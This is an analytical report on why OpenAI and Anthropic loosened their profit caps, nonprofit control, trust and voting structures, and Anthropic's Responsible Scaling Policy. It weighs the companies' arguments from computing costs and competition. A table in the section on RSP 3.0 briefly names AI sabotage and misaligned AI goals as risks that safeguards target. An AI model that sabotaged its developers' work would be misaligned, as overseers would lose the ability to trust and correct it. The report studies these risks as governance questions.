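# Why AI company leaders say they loosened the rules meant to bind them

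## The constraints AI companies adopted and how they were loosened

Several leading AI companies have adopted unusual legal structures and public promises that limit what their leaders and investors may do. These constraints may give an outside body power over the board, cap investors' profits, or commit the company to hold back a model until certain safeguards are in place. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has revised its constraints more than once since 2019. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, rewrote its main safety policy in February 2026 and set out a new voting structure before it sold shares to the public that autumn. Leaders of both companies have publicly explained these changes, and critics have disputed both the changes and the explanations.

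### The constraints

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. It defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that does most economically valuable work better than people.

In March 2019, OpenAI created a for-profit company, OpenAI LP, and put it under the control of its nonprofit's board. According to OpenAI (2019), every investor and employee signed an agreement that the company's duty to its charter came before their own financial stake. Only board members without a stake could vote on decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict. These rules were meant to stop people with money in the company from steering it away from its mission.

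OpenAI's profit cap limited its first investors to 100 times what they put in, with anything beyond that going to the nonprofit. The company expected to set lower multiples in later rounds. The cap was meant to prevent a small group of shareholders from keeping most of the wealth if AGI arrived, but it was so high that investors who put in $100 million could collect $10 billion before the nonprofit received any excess.

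A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests with a stated public benefit and the interests of the people the company affects. Directors may accept lower returns for shareholders, but they are not required to put the public benefit first. Anthropic, a PBC, has warned investors that it may delay or abandon business opportunities for the sake of its stated purpose, NDTV Profit reported.

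Anthropic also created a Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. The trust has places for five trustees with no financial stake in the company, and Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, reported that it can appoint and remove four of the seven directors. It holds this power through a single Class T share and is meant to keep commercial pressure from deciding who holds the board majority. The trustees do not run the company and cannot directly dismiss its chief executive.

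Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023 as a set of if-then commitments. If a model crossed a capability threshold, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, the company would introduce stricter safeguards. Anthropic (2026) recalled that it had wanted the policy to make safeguards a requirement for training and launching new models, so that capabilities would not outpace safeguards. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months.

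### What counts as loosening

A change loosens a constraint if the constraint then applies in fewer cases, has milder consequences when broken, or leaves more to the judgement of the people it bound. Calling a change a loosening doesn't imply that it was wise or unwise, since a company can have good reasons to loosen a rule that no longer works. The right comparison is with the arrangement in force just before the change, not with an ordinary company or a proposal that nobody carried out.

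Version 3.0 of the RSP, which Anthropic published in February 2026, is a fairly clear case of loosening. The older policy required safeguards at certain capability thresholds, whatever other companies did. The new one separates the measures Anthropic plans to take regardless of its rivals from a more ambitious list it recommends to the whole industry, so its unilateral commitments cover fewer cases. Anthropic also now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that it describes as nonbinding and on which it will grade its own progress. Missing one of these goals has milder consequences than breaking a requirement.

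Two facts complicate that reading. Anthropic had left its safeguards for the most capable future models largely undefined, so part of what it gave up was a promise to write strict rules later and follow them unilaterally. The company also took on new duties. It must publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months and, in certain circumstances, submit the report to outside reviewers, although none of its models required that review as of February 2026.

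OpenAI's March 2019 change is harder to classify because the company took on investors and introduced a new limit, the profit cap, in the same step. In its founding statement, it had promised to advance digital intelligence "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Until 2019 it had no investors and relied on donations, which OpenAI (2024) later put at $137 million in cash plus credits and discounts for computing. As a charity it had no owners, so nobody could take a profit. After the change, investors and employees could take one, up to a multiple that OpenAI negotiated with each of them in advance.

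OpenAI LP was tightly limited compared with an ordinary start-up, where returns are uncapped, but less so than OpenAI had been a month earlier. OpenAI had barred all private gain, and now it barred only gain above a level that its leaders agreed with investors. It is less clear that the mission became easier to abandon. The new contracts gave the charter written priority over investors' financial interests, and a voting rule kept board members with a stake out of decisions on payouts, though OpenAI had needed neither protection when it had no investors.

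On balance, the 2019 change loosened OpenAI's bar on private profit, though safeguards made up for part of the loosening. This is true even if there may have been a good reason for the change. One could argue that without capital OpenAI would have fallen behind, and its stricter rule would then have governed an unimportant laboratory.

### The changes from 2019 to 2026

| Date | Company | Old constraint | New arrangement | Main reason given |
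|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2019 | OpenAI | Nonprofit with no investors | For-profit company under nonprofit control, with capped returns | Billions needed for computing and staff |
| December 2024 (proposed) | OpenAI | Nonprofit control and profit cap | PBC to run the business; nonprofit to hold shares and do charitable work | Investors want conventional shares |
| May 2025 (revised plan) | OpenAI | Nonprofit control and profit cap | PBC with ordinary shares and no cap; nonprofit to keep control | The cap suited a world with one dominant AGI project |
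| October 2025 (completed) | OpenAI | Nonprofit control and profit cap | OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI Group PBC and holds 26% of it | Simpler structure, with more money for the nonprofit |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Safeguards tied to capability thresholds, whatever rivals do | RSP 3.0: narrower unilateral commitments, public goals, advice to the industry | One company cannot easily meet the strictest requirements alone |
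| September to October 2026 | Anthropic | Trust with power to elect directors | Trust elects four of seven directors; founders hold 50.1% of other shareholder votes | Founders are best placed to guard the mission |

OpenAI's December 2024 proposal would have gone furthest. A public benefit corporation would have run and controlled the business, while the nonprofit would have hired its own staff for charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. Nonprofit control had been meant to keep the interests of those who would finance the mission secondary, but OpenAI complained that the existing structure did not let the board directly consider those interests.

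The company withdrew that part of the plan five months later. OpenAI (2025) attributed the decision to conversations with civic leaders and with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who had been reviewing the restructuring. The May plan looks stricter than the December proposal, but compared with the structure then in force, it kept nonprofit control and dropped the cap in favour of what Sam Altman, the chief executive, called "a normal capital structure where everyone has stock".

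*Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) announced the completed change on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a 26% stake, then worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Under the cap, the nonprofit would have received everything above the investors' ceiling. It now receives a fixed share of any gain, plus a warrant (a right to obtain more stock) that pays out if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. The Foundation gained wealth it can use before AGI exists, but gave up its claim to everything above the ceiling if OpenAI succeeds on the scale its founders imagined.

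Control is a more mixed case. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) records the terms on which the state agreed not to object to OpenAI's restructuring. The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. Its Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model even where the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. These powers come with a special class of stock, Class N, and do not depend on the size of the Foundation's investment. Bracy (2026) pointed out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the Foundation could therefore sell its entire 26% stake and still control the board.

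The memorandum also requires the company's directors to consider only the mission, and not stockholders' financial interests, when they decide on safety and security. On other matters they balance interests as the directors of any PBC do. In 2019 the mission took priority in everything OpenAI LP did, so it now takes priority in fewer of the decisions made by the business's directors. Not For Private Gain, a campaign against the restructuring, had objected that under the May 2025 plan the directors of a PBC would have no duty to place the charitable mission above investors.

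When OpenAI restructured, Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* described the boards of the Foundation and the company as virtually identical. Only Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sat on the Foundation's board but not the company's. This overlap weakens the defense that the Foundation's directors still owe their duty to the mission and choose the company's directors. OpenAI promised that a second Foundation director would leave the company's board within a year. In September 2026 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined the Foundation's board with only a non-voting observer's seat at the company.

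Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus for its public share offering kept the trust's board majority and gave the founders a new kind of power. Lichtenberg (2026) described the mechanism in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The seven co-founders jointly own a company, Founder LLC, which holds one Class F share. That share carries 50.1% of the votes on nearly everything shareholders decide, including the election of the three directors whom the trust does not choose. It brings no right to profits, and Anthropic cannot dilute it by issuing more stock. It lapses once Founder LLC has had fewer than three of the founders as members for 90 days, whereas the trust's Class T share has no expiry date.

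Whether the Class F share loosens Anthropic's constraints depends on the constraint. The share protects the company from investors who might want faster growth and less caution, and so serves the same end as the trust. It also means that public shareholders cannot outvote the founders on anything, which leaves more to the founders' judgement. Anthropic's prospectus called the co-founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to a Reuters report carried by KSL. The same report noted that stock-exchange rules exempt Anthropic from having an independent nominating and governance committee, because the trust controls the board, and that the company has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, one of its founders, on that committee. The trust still elects a majority of the board, so the change is at most a partial loosening, and a much smaller one than RSP 3.0.

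Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, so the new voting structure is in force. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reported that the shares opened at $111.50, above the offer price of $83, and that the IPO raised a record $81.3 billion. OpenAI filed for its own IPO in June 2026, according to Business Today's *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power* (2026), but there is no sign that it has changed its structure again. On 4 December 2026, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) still described the Foundation as controlling the business.

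### Who gives the reasons

A public justification is the reason a leader or company gives for a change, whether or not that reason caused it. It is evidence about a founder's thinking only if a founder gave it, and many of the explanations came from someone else.

Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, two of OpenAI's co-founders, signed the 2019 announcement. The December 2024 proposal carries only the company's name. In May 2025 Altman, also a co-founder, set out his reasons in a letter to employees, and Bret Taylor, who chairs the board, wrote a short preface about the attorneys general. Taylor alone signed the October 2025 announcement. He is not a co-founder, and his account of the board's reasons may not match Altman's.

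Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists the roles of Anthropic's seven co-founders: Dario Amodei is chief executive, his sister Daniela is president and chairs the board, Jared Kaplan is chief science officer, and Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah hold other senior positions. The post that introduced RSP 3.0 appeared under the company's name rather than any co-founder's. Holden Karnofsky, who has also defended Anthropic's approach, is an employee but not a co-founder. He sat on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit when OpenAI announced its profit cap in 2019.

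On the day of Anthropic's listing, its co-founder Dario Amodei said the company would take as long as it needed to be confident that its systems were safe. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he said, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reported. It is less clear who at Anthropic would make such a decision. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen nothing explicitly requiring the board to decide whether to release a dangerous model.

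The changes have three main possible explanations. The leaders may have come to believe something new about the risks of AI, or about which rules reduce them. Their incentives may have shifted as the technology became more expensive, the possible rewards grew and competitors drew closer. Or the structures may never have been designed to be binding, so leaders could revise them once keeping them became a disadvantage.

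## The argument from the cost of computing

OpenAI has twice given the same reason for changing its structure: the most advanced AI needs more computing power than a charity can pay for. Its leaders made this case in March 2019, when OpenAI first took on investors. The company repeated it in December 2024, when it proposed to end the nonprofit's control of the business. The argument has four steps:

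1. OpenAI must build the most advanced AI to fulfil its mission.
2. Building it takes more compute (chips, data centres and electricity) than donations can buy.
3. Investors who can supply that much money will not accept the old terms.
4. The old terms must therefore change.

"The old terms" meant different things in 2019 and 2024. In 2019 OpenAI could not offer investors any return, so almost by definition they would not invest. By 2024 the old terms were the profit cap and nonprofit control, and investors had already put billions of dollars into the company under both. The argument is much easier to defend for the 2019 change than for the 2024 proposal.

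### Does the mission require OpenAI to build AGI?

OpenAI's mission, that AGI should benefit all of humanity, does not specify who should build it. Not for Private Gain (2025) made this point in an open letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, signed by legal scholars, economists, AI researchers and former OpenAI employees. The letter quoted Greg Brockman, the company's president, who said in a 2019 interview that "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it". It also cited OpenAI's Charter, a 2018 statement of principles under which OpenAI would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others build beneficial AGI. OpenAI also promised in the Charter that if a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it.

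OpenAI's reply, in the same Charter, is that it has to work at the cutting edge to influence how AGI affects society, because advocacy on policy and safety would not be enough. In its December 2024 post, OpenAI added that releasing products had taught it how much real-world safety differs from what it had expected in the laboratory. It also claimed that its pursuit of leadership could inspire other organisations to advance the mission.

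This is a reasonable case for building AGI as a means to the mission. But if building AGI is only a means, OpenAI has to weigh it against whatever it gives up to build it. A change that makes the company better at building AGI but less bound to use it for everyone's benefit could set the mission back.

The letter Not for Private Gain argued that OpenAI's most significant difference from its competitors was its legal duty to put humanity first, and that the December 2024 plan would have removed that duty. In 2015 Altman had written to Elon Musk, another co-founder, that it would be good for "someone other than Google" to develop advanced AI first. That reason for building AGI gets weaker as OpenAI becomes more like the companies it was founded to beat. OpenAI's mission gives it a reason to stay near the frontier only while it keeps enough of the constraints that set it apart.

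### Could donations have paid for it?

OpenAI's founders did not at first believe that they needed enormous computers. In February 2016 Ilya Sutskever, later the company's chief scientist, told Musk that ideas from top researchers mattered more than massive computer clusters. By June 2017 he had changed his mind, because engineers had learned to combine hundreds of processors on one experiment. Before that, a large cluster let a laboratory run more experiments but could not make a single large experiment run faster, so a university could still compete with Google. Sutskever estimated that the smallest cluster a competitive laboratory needed had become 10 to 100 times larger.

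A month later he proposed that OpenAI expand from 600 graphics processors to 5,000. He put the cost at no more than $12 million for the hardware, plus $5 million to $6 million to run it over the following year. He expected hardware spending to grow exponentially after that, but thought AGI could "ultimately be built with less than $10B in hardware".

OpenAI (2024) published these emails in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, a post responding to Musk's lawsuit. OpenAI chose which emails to release and had a legal interest in the choice. Still, Sutskever wrote them nearly two years before the company took on investors, and he gave specific reasons for changing his view. They are good evidence that the founders sincerely believed they needed more compute.

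Donations fell far short of that need. OpenAI had raised $137 million in cash, about 1.4% of $10 billion. It also received cloud credits and discounts, which it valued at $1.8 million from Amazon and at least $50 million each from Microsoft's Azure and Google Cloud. The founders and their associates had pledged $1 billion in 2015, but OpenAI claims that only about $130 million arrived, according to The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say over Sam Altman*. Part of the shortfall came from a quarrel in September 2017, when talks over a for-profit company broke down and Musk told the other founders that he would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to stay.

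In January 2018 Brockman reported on conversations with possible backers who believed that AGI might arrive within ten years. He wrote that they had an appetite for donations and a "very large appetite for investments". Altman later said that OpenAI had tried and failed to raise enough money as a nonprofit. Brockman had also considered public money. Under his July 2017 plan, OpenAI would go from a nonprofit to a for-profit company with its own hardware, and then become a government project at an unspecified date.

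However, OpenAI was not about to run out of money when it changed its structure. In December 2018 Altman told Musk that the organisation should have enough for about two more years, even with aggressive growth. Musk replied that several hundred million dollars would not be enough and that OpenAI needed billions a year immediately. Three months later Brockman and Sutskever announced OpenAI LP and wrote in the OpenAI post that the organisation had "decided to scale much faster than we'd planned". Donations could have supported a research laboratory for some time, but not the much larger project OpenAI's leaders had now chosen, and waiting until the money was nearly gone would have been risky.

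### How the estimate grew

In March 2019 OpenAI said it would need "billions of dollars" over the coming years for cloud computing, supercomputers and staff. In December 2024 it recalled that in 2019 it had expected to raise about $10 billion to build AGI. This fits Sutskever's 2017 email fairly well, although he was counting only hardware and the $10 billion covered all the capital OpenAI would need. The company therefore probably did not invent the recollection to suit its new plan.

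The estimates then rose quickly. In his May 2025 letter to employees, which OpenAI published, Altman wrote that the founders could not have foreseen needing "hundreds of billions of dollars of compute". He put the eventual cost of the company's goals at trillions of dollars (Fortune, 2025). When OpenAI completed its restructuring that October, Altman described plans for about 30 gigawatts of data-centre capacity, three times what he had announced in January. He said OpenAI would eventually need hundreds of billions of dollars a year in revenue to support such an investment (The Star, *Altman touts trillion-dollar AI vision as OpenAI restructures to chase scale*, 2025).

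In February 2026 OpenAI told investors that it planned to spend about $600 billion on compute by 2030. By July it had raised the projection to $750 billion, according to *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B* (Hess, 2026). A company presentation from July gave a figure of about $856 billion for 2026 to 2030, according to a September article, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026). Stan cautioned that the February target covered compute while the presentation covered compute and infrastructure, so part of the increase may come from a change in definition.

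The $856 billion figure is more than 85 times Sutskever's upper limit, but it covers more. Sutskever was estimating the cost of the hardware needed to build AGI. The newer projections also include the cost of running models for customers, who pay for at least some of it. Partners also finance much of the construction.

OpenAI's negative free cash flow, the amount by which its spending exceeds the money its business brings in, is a better guide to how much it must raise. Stan reported a projected total of $278 billion for 2026 to 2030, down from about $305 billion in a May forecast. The $278 billion is roughly a third of the planned spending on compute and infrastructure. OpenAI expected to use $45 billion of cash in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027, according to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026). Even by this measure, OpenAI needs about 2,000 times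 what it raised in cash donations, and it is hard to see how any charity could collect that much.

But the argument has a problem, because the capped structure had already raised more from one investor than OpenAI had once expected to need to build AGI. Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion by 2024, according to The Fletcher School. The structure had worked as its designers intended, but OpenAI had not built AGI by then, its estimate of the cost had risen, and it wanted new terms for the next round of money.

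Something similar had happened on a smaller scale. In 2019 OpenAI planned to develop new technology rather than commercial products, and hoped to put off working out how to make a return until it had created safe AGI. By 2020, it later explained, to raise more capital it had to show that its technology could earn revenue before AGI, so it built its first product. The cost of building "the most advanced AI" is not fixed, because the frontier moves as OpenAI and others spend more. If a higher cost estimate is always enough to justify new terms, the argument sets no limit on what OpenAI may give up.

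### How the profit cap worked

TechCrunch calculated in 2019 that under the 100x cap, someone who invested $10 million could receive up to $1 billion. If the investment produced $1.5 billion, the nonprofit would receive the remaining $500 million. Some critics thought the cap was so high that it hardly limited returns. TechCrunch suggested that a cap of 10 or 20 times the investment might have achieved many of the same goals.

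OpenAI negotiated separate caps with later investors, and Altman said in 2021 that the multiple was in "single digits now", according to *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*. The effect of a lower multiple depends on the price the investor paid, so it may be less strict than it sounds.

Suppose an investor buys shares when the company is worth *V*, with returns capped at *m* times the investment. If the investor's percentage of the company stays the same, the stake reaches the cap when the company is worth *m* × *V*. The examples below use hypothetical terms.

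| Company's value when the investor bought in | Cap | Value above which the cap binds |
|---|---|---|
| $3 billion | 100x | $300 billion |
| $300 billion | 10x | $3 trillion |
| $300 billion | 100x | $30 trillion |
| $852 billion | 10x | $8.52 trillion |

Dilution raises these thresholds. When a company issues new shares, existing investors own a smaller percentage of it, so the company must be worth more before their stakes reach the cap. If dilution reduced the second investor's percentage by a fifth, that investor's stake would reach the cap at a valuation of $3.75 trillion instead of $3 trillion.

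OpenAI was valued at about $300 billion in the spring of 2025. Ignoring dilution, an investor who had bought in at a $3 billion valuation with a 100x cap would have reached the limit on paper, while a new investor with a 10x cap would have been far from its limit. A 2025 column carried by Advisor Perspectives similarly said that SoftBank was unlikely to make 100 times its $30 billion investment, while early backers such as Khosla Ventures, Infosys and Peter Thiel stood to gain more from the removal of the cap.

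The argument from cost does not easily explain why early investors should keep more of the profits. They had already put in their money, so raising their share would not by itself pay for new chips. OpenAI could answer that new investors wanted everyone to hold the same simple kind of share, or that it needed the consent of existing investors such as Microsoft to restructure. Both answers are plausible, but under the second, the early investors would be getting their extra gains in exchange for their consent, not because new investors had demanded it.

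OpenAI may also have relaxed the cap without abolishing it. The Economist reported in November 2023 that a rule change would raise the cap by 20% a year from 2025. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* cites an earlier report of the change by The Information, a technology news outlet, but notes that OpenAI had not acknowledged it. The change is likely but unconfirmed. If the increases compounded, a 100x cap would reach about 249x after five years and 619x after ten. An investment that grew by less than 20% a year would never reach its cap.

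If the reports are right, OpenAI had already made its terms much more generous to patient investors before it told the public that investors needed ordinary shares. Removing the cap in 2025 would then have cost the nonprofit less than the original 100x figure suggests. OpenAI would also have had a milder option than removing the cap, although it is unclear whether the new investors would have accepted it.

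### What did the investors demand?

In its December 2024 post, OpenAI wrote that investors wanted to back it but needed "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness" to provide as much capital as it now required. The contracts that investors had reportedly signed are the best support for this claim.

The $6.6 billion that OpenAI raised in late 2024 would turn into debt unless the company converted to a more traditional business with uncapped shares, according to The Fletcher School. Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025) reported that OpenAI had two years to convert, while a later round led by SoftBank required it to restructure by the end of 2025. Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control* put the amount investors could reclaim from the two rounds at $26.6 billion, plus interest.

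OpenAI confirmed the general nature of these terms in a court filing quoted in Not for Private Gain. According to the filing, investors had insisted on conditions that would free them from some funding commitments, or let them redeem their money with interest, if OpenAI failed to "simplify its capital structure".

However, investors had already funded OpenAI under the old terms. In late 2024, OpenAI raised what Fortune (2024) reported was the largest venture capital round in history at the time, while both the cap and nonprofit control were in force. Investors accepted those terms for a while, in return for a promise that OpenAI would change them.

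OpenAI also chose to make that promise. After it signed, failing to restructure could cost it billions of dollars, which made the change look more necessary. Not for Private Gain urged the attorneys general to find out whether the board had formally approved a round with such conditions, and what information it had received. A company cannot fairly treat a deadline it agreed to as if outsiders had imposed it. OpenAI might reply that nobody offered it the money on better terms, which could well be true.

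It is less clear why investors disliked the old arrangement. In the court filing, OpenAI emphasised that its profit interests were less familiar than the shares its competitors offered. Obsolete doubted that complexity was the main problem. A cap costs investors nothing if they never expect to reach it, so their resistance suggests they saw a real chance of enormous profits. This reading is also hard to reconcile with Altman's separate claim that the cap no longer made sense in a world of many AGI companies.

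Investors probably found the structure confusing and also wanted the extreme profits reserved for the nonprofit. OpenAI could have addressed the confusion by simplifying the structure while preserving the nonprofit's claim to those profits in some other form. Only the investors' desire for the profits explains why the nonprofit should end up with less.

Neither explanation shows that the nonprofit had to give up control. The cap determined who received the profits, and nonprofit control determined who appointed the directors and what they had to put first. OpenAI's only argument for also changing control was that the board could not directly consider investors' interests. Not for Private Gain answered that the board could already consider those interests whenever doing so helped the charitable purpose, and was barred only from putting them ahead of that purpose.

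The investors' contracts may not have required an end to nonprofit control either. After OpenAI changed its plan in May 2025 to keep the nonprofit in control, Palazzolo, Mascarenhas and Efrati reported OpenAI's position that a public benefit corporation with ordinary stock would satisfy its commitments to investors such as Thrive Capital and SoftBank. OpenAI had an interest in reading the contracts this way, but if it was right, its December 2024 plan went further than the contracts required.

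### What happened when OpenAI kept nonprofit control

OpenAI's change of plan was an unusually good test of the argument. If large investors would not fund a company under outside control, OpenAI should have struggled to raise money after May 2025. Without pressure from the attorneys general, OpenAI would probably have ended nonprofit control, and nobody would have learned whether it needed to.

In March 2026 OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, according to SmartAsset's *OpenAI IPO Date*. That was more than 18 times what it raised in its late-2024 round. In May 2025 Fortune had asked how the nonprofit could stay in charge once investors put in such large sums for equity. The OpenAI Foundation kept control through its Class N stock, whose power over the board does not shrink as OpenAI sells ordinary shares.

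Anthropic is a second case. It had raised $141.1 billion by 30 June 2026 and still held $112.4 billion of it in cash, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic's IPO prospectus*. The total includes money raised before Anthropic had its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with the power to elect directors. But a company with that much unspent cash was not short of willing investors while the trust had that power, and its record public offering went ahead with the trust in place.

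These results don't show that investors will accept every kind of outside control. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic's founders and employees can together overrule the trust. Most of OpenAI's directors sit on both the Foundation's board and the company's. Investors may also have remembered November 2023, when OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman, most of the staff threatened to leave, and he returned within days. They may have been willing to fund a company under outside control because they did not expect the controllers to overrule its management often.

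Anthropic was also growing fast, and investors tend to forgive unusual governance in a company growing that fast. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier. OpenAI's more recent fundraising suggests that investors' enthusiasm has some limits. Denar's *„OpenAI“ очекува годинава да потроши 45 милијарди долари* reports that in December 2026 the company was seeking $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, after earlier aiming for at least $30 billion at $1.4 trillion. The lower target could reflect concerns about spending, competition or the market, so it is weak evidence of how investors view the Foundation's control.

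Neither case tests a profit cap, because OpenAI had removed its cap before the March 2026 round and Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a form that doesn't limit investors' returns. The nearest evidence is Microsoft's investment of more than $13 billion in OpenAI under the old structure. The comparison is imperfect because Microsoft also received a licence to OpenAI's pre-AGI technology, which an ordinary financial investor would not get.

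### What the argument justifies

The cost of computing was a good reason for OpenAI to take on investors in 2019 and a fairly good reason to offer them ordinary shares in 2025. OpenAI needed far more money than it had ever raised under the cap, and its investors had written their demand for a simpler structure into their contracts. It might have raised $122 billion with a looser cap, but that would have been a considerable risk.

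Even so, neither the price of chips nor a need for ordinary shares determines how much the nonprofit should have received for giving up its claim to profits above the cap. In comparing the old and new structures, Not for Private Gain described the value of the Foundation's warrant as unspecified. The warrant shows that a company can issue ordinary shares and still reserve part of an extreme gain for a charity, but how large that part should be was a matter for negotiation.

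The argument does not justify ending outside control. Investors might lose money if the Foundation blocked a profitable product, but OpenAI has not shown that this possibility kept them from investing, and it later raised a record sum with the Foundation in charge. In December 2024 the company presented a plan without nonprofit control as the way to raise the necessary capital, but it now says a structure with nonprofit control lets it raise capital and attract the staff it needs.

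## The argument from competition

When Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, its leaders cited competition rather than a shortage of money. They argued that if one careful developer stops while the others carry on, the world may be no safer and could be worse off. That reasoning would apply even to a company with unlimited funds. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, told TIME magazine that it made little sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". OpenAI had used a version of this argument in its 2025 safety framework, and Google had used another when it dropped a pledge on weapons.

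### What the earlier policy required

Version 3.0 replaced Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025). Under the older policy, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels.

Anthropic grouped the safeguards required at each capability threshold into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-3 covered misuse of a model and theft of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) by criminals and other attackers without state backing. ASL-4 security would have covered theft by states, but Anthropic had not yet worked out the details.

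Anthropic had to show that a new model fell well short of a threshold or else act as though the model had crossed it. When a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that were not ready, the company could use stopgaps that gave the same assurance, such as blocking some answers or keeping the weights on an isolated network. If no stopgap was good enough, it had to withdraw the model from use or, where the weakness was in security, delete the weights. It also could not train another model of equal or greater capability until the security standard was in place. Anthropic expected that it would rarely need the harsher steps.

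It spelled out this sequence only for ASL-3. For higher thresholds, it promised to define the safeguards before training or deploying a model that reached those thresholds. If it then could not put those safeguards in place, it would have had to wait until it could, unless it used an escape clause about careless rivals.

### What version 3.0 changed

The table compares those requirements with the company's own plan and its advice to the industry in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026).

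| What the AI can do | Version 2.2 requirement | Version 3.0 company plan | Version 3.0 advice to the industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | ASL-3 safeguards against misuse and theft | Keep or improve the ASL-3 protections | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams are not much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Help expert teams make new chemical or biological weapons | ASL-4 safeguards expected, with details to follow | Extend ASL-3 protections to more uses; advise governments on early detection | Make the same argument for well-funded attackers |
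| Do all the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher | ASL-3 security, plus a written case that the risks from misaligned models are acceptable | Threshold dropped | Threshold dropped |
| Commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely | No separate threshold | Report on the models' abilities, behaviour and monitoring | Make a strong argument that the AI will not do so |
| Double the pace of AI progress | At least ASL-4 security, with a written case also expected | Security research, full logs of AI development, alignment tests and outside review | Make a strong argument that covers state-backed users, company insiders and the AI's own goals |

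In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund pointed out that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in use. The looser rules apply to future models. For example, Anthropic used to require protection against theft by states once AI could double the pace of AI progress. It now only recommends that protection, and its own plan is to research unconventional ways of achieving it.

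Anthropic kept a duty to delay "highly capable" models in two situations. For now, the term means models that could compress two years of AI progress into one. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it must delay its own until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it must delay its own until it contains the risk at least as well as they do.

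The old policy required Anthropic to assume a model was dangerous if it was unsure. Under these duties, uncertainty has the opposite effect, because Anthropic must delay only when it has good evidence about its competitors. It warned that it would often lack that evidence.

Anthropic did set extra requirements for using this argument. Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, approve a report on the models' risks. If the decision to go ahead rests heavily on the claim that Anthropic adds little to the risk its rivals already pose, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report too. The report must also compare rivals' models and safeguards with Anthropic's, and list what the company has done to press for regulation. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought that appropriate, even if the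 policy did not require it.

### Why Anthropic gave up the promise

The argument begins with a prediction that rivals will not stop. If so, a lone pause hardly lowers the total risk, because other companies will soon build models as dangerous as the one the careful company held back. A company that falls behind can also do less useful safety research and has less influence over laws and industry standards. A promise to pause would therefore commit the company to making matters worse. In the words of Anthropic's policy, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The company added that this situation had not yet arisen, but looked likely enough to prepare for.

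In 2023 Anthropic knew that it might be unable to provide the strictest safeguards alone, but it expected that by the time it needed them, the danger would be plain and governments would help. It later gave two reasons why this had not happened. The first was that the evidence was unclear. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but even a long laboratory trial had not shown that the risk was high. The second was that governments had moved slowly and policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth.

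Anthropic also claimed that the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to put in place. It cited a report in which RAND, a research institute, judged its top grade of security for model weights, SL5, "currently not possible". This evidence is weaker than it looks, because SL4, one grade lower, may be achievable even if SL5 is not. Anthropic now recommends security roughly at SL4 even for AI that could double the pace of progress. The old policy's minimum at that threshold was ASL-4, which Williams and Freund equate with SL4, although Anthropic had expected that it might need more.

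Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, sees no plausible way for Anthropic to protect its models against states soon enough unless it pauses, possibly for years, or gives security so much priority that the effect is similar. Anthropic's leaders think there is a reasonable chance that models will cross the relevant thresholds within about two years. In the May 2025 version of the policy, the company still called its required safeguards achievable "with sufficient investment and advance planning". Both statements could be true if the models improved faster than the company had planned for.

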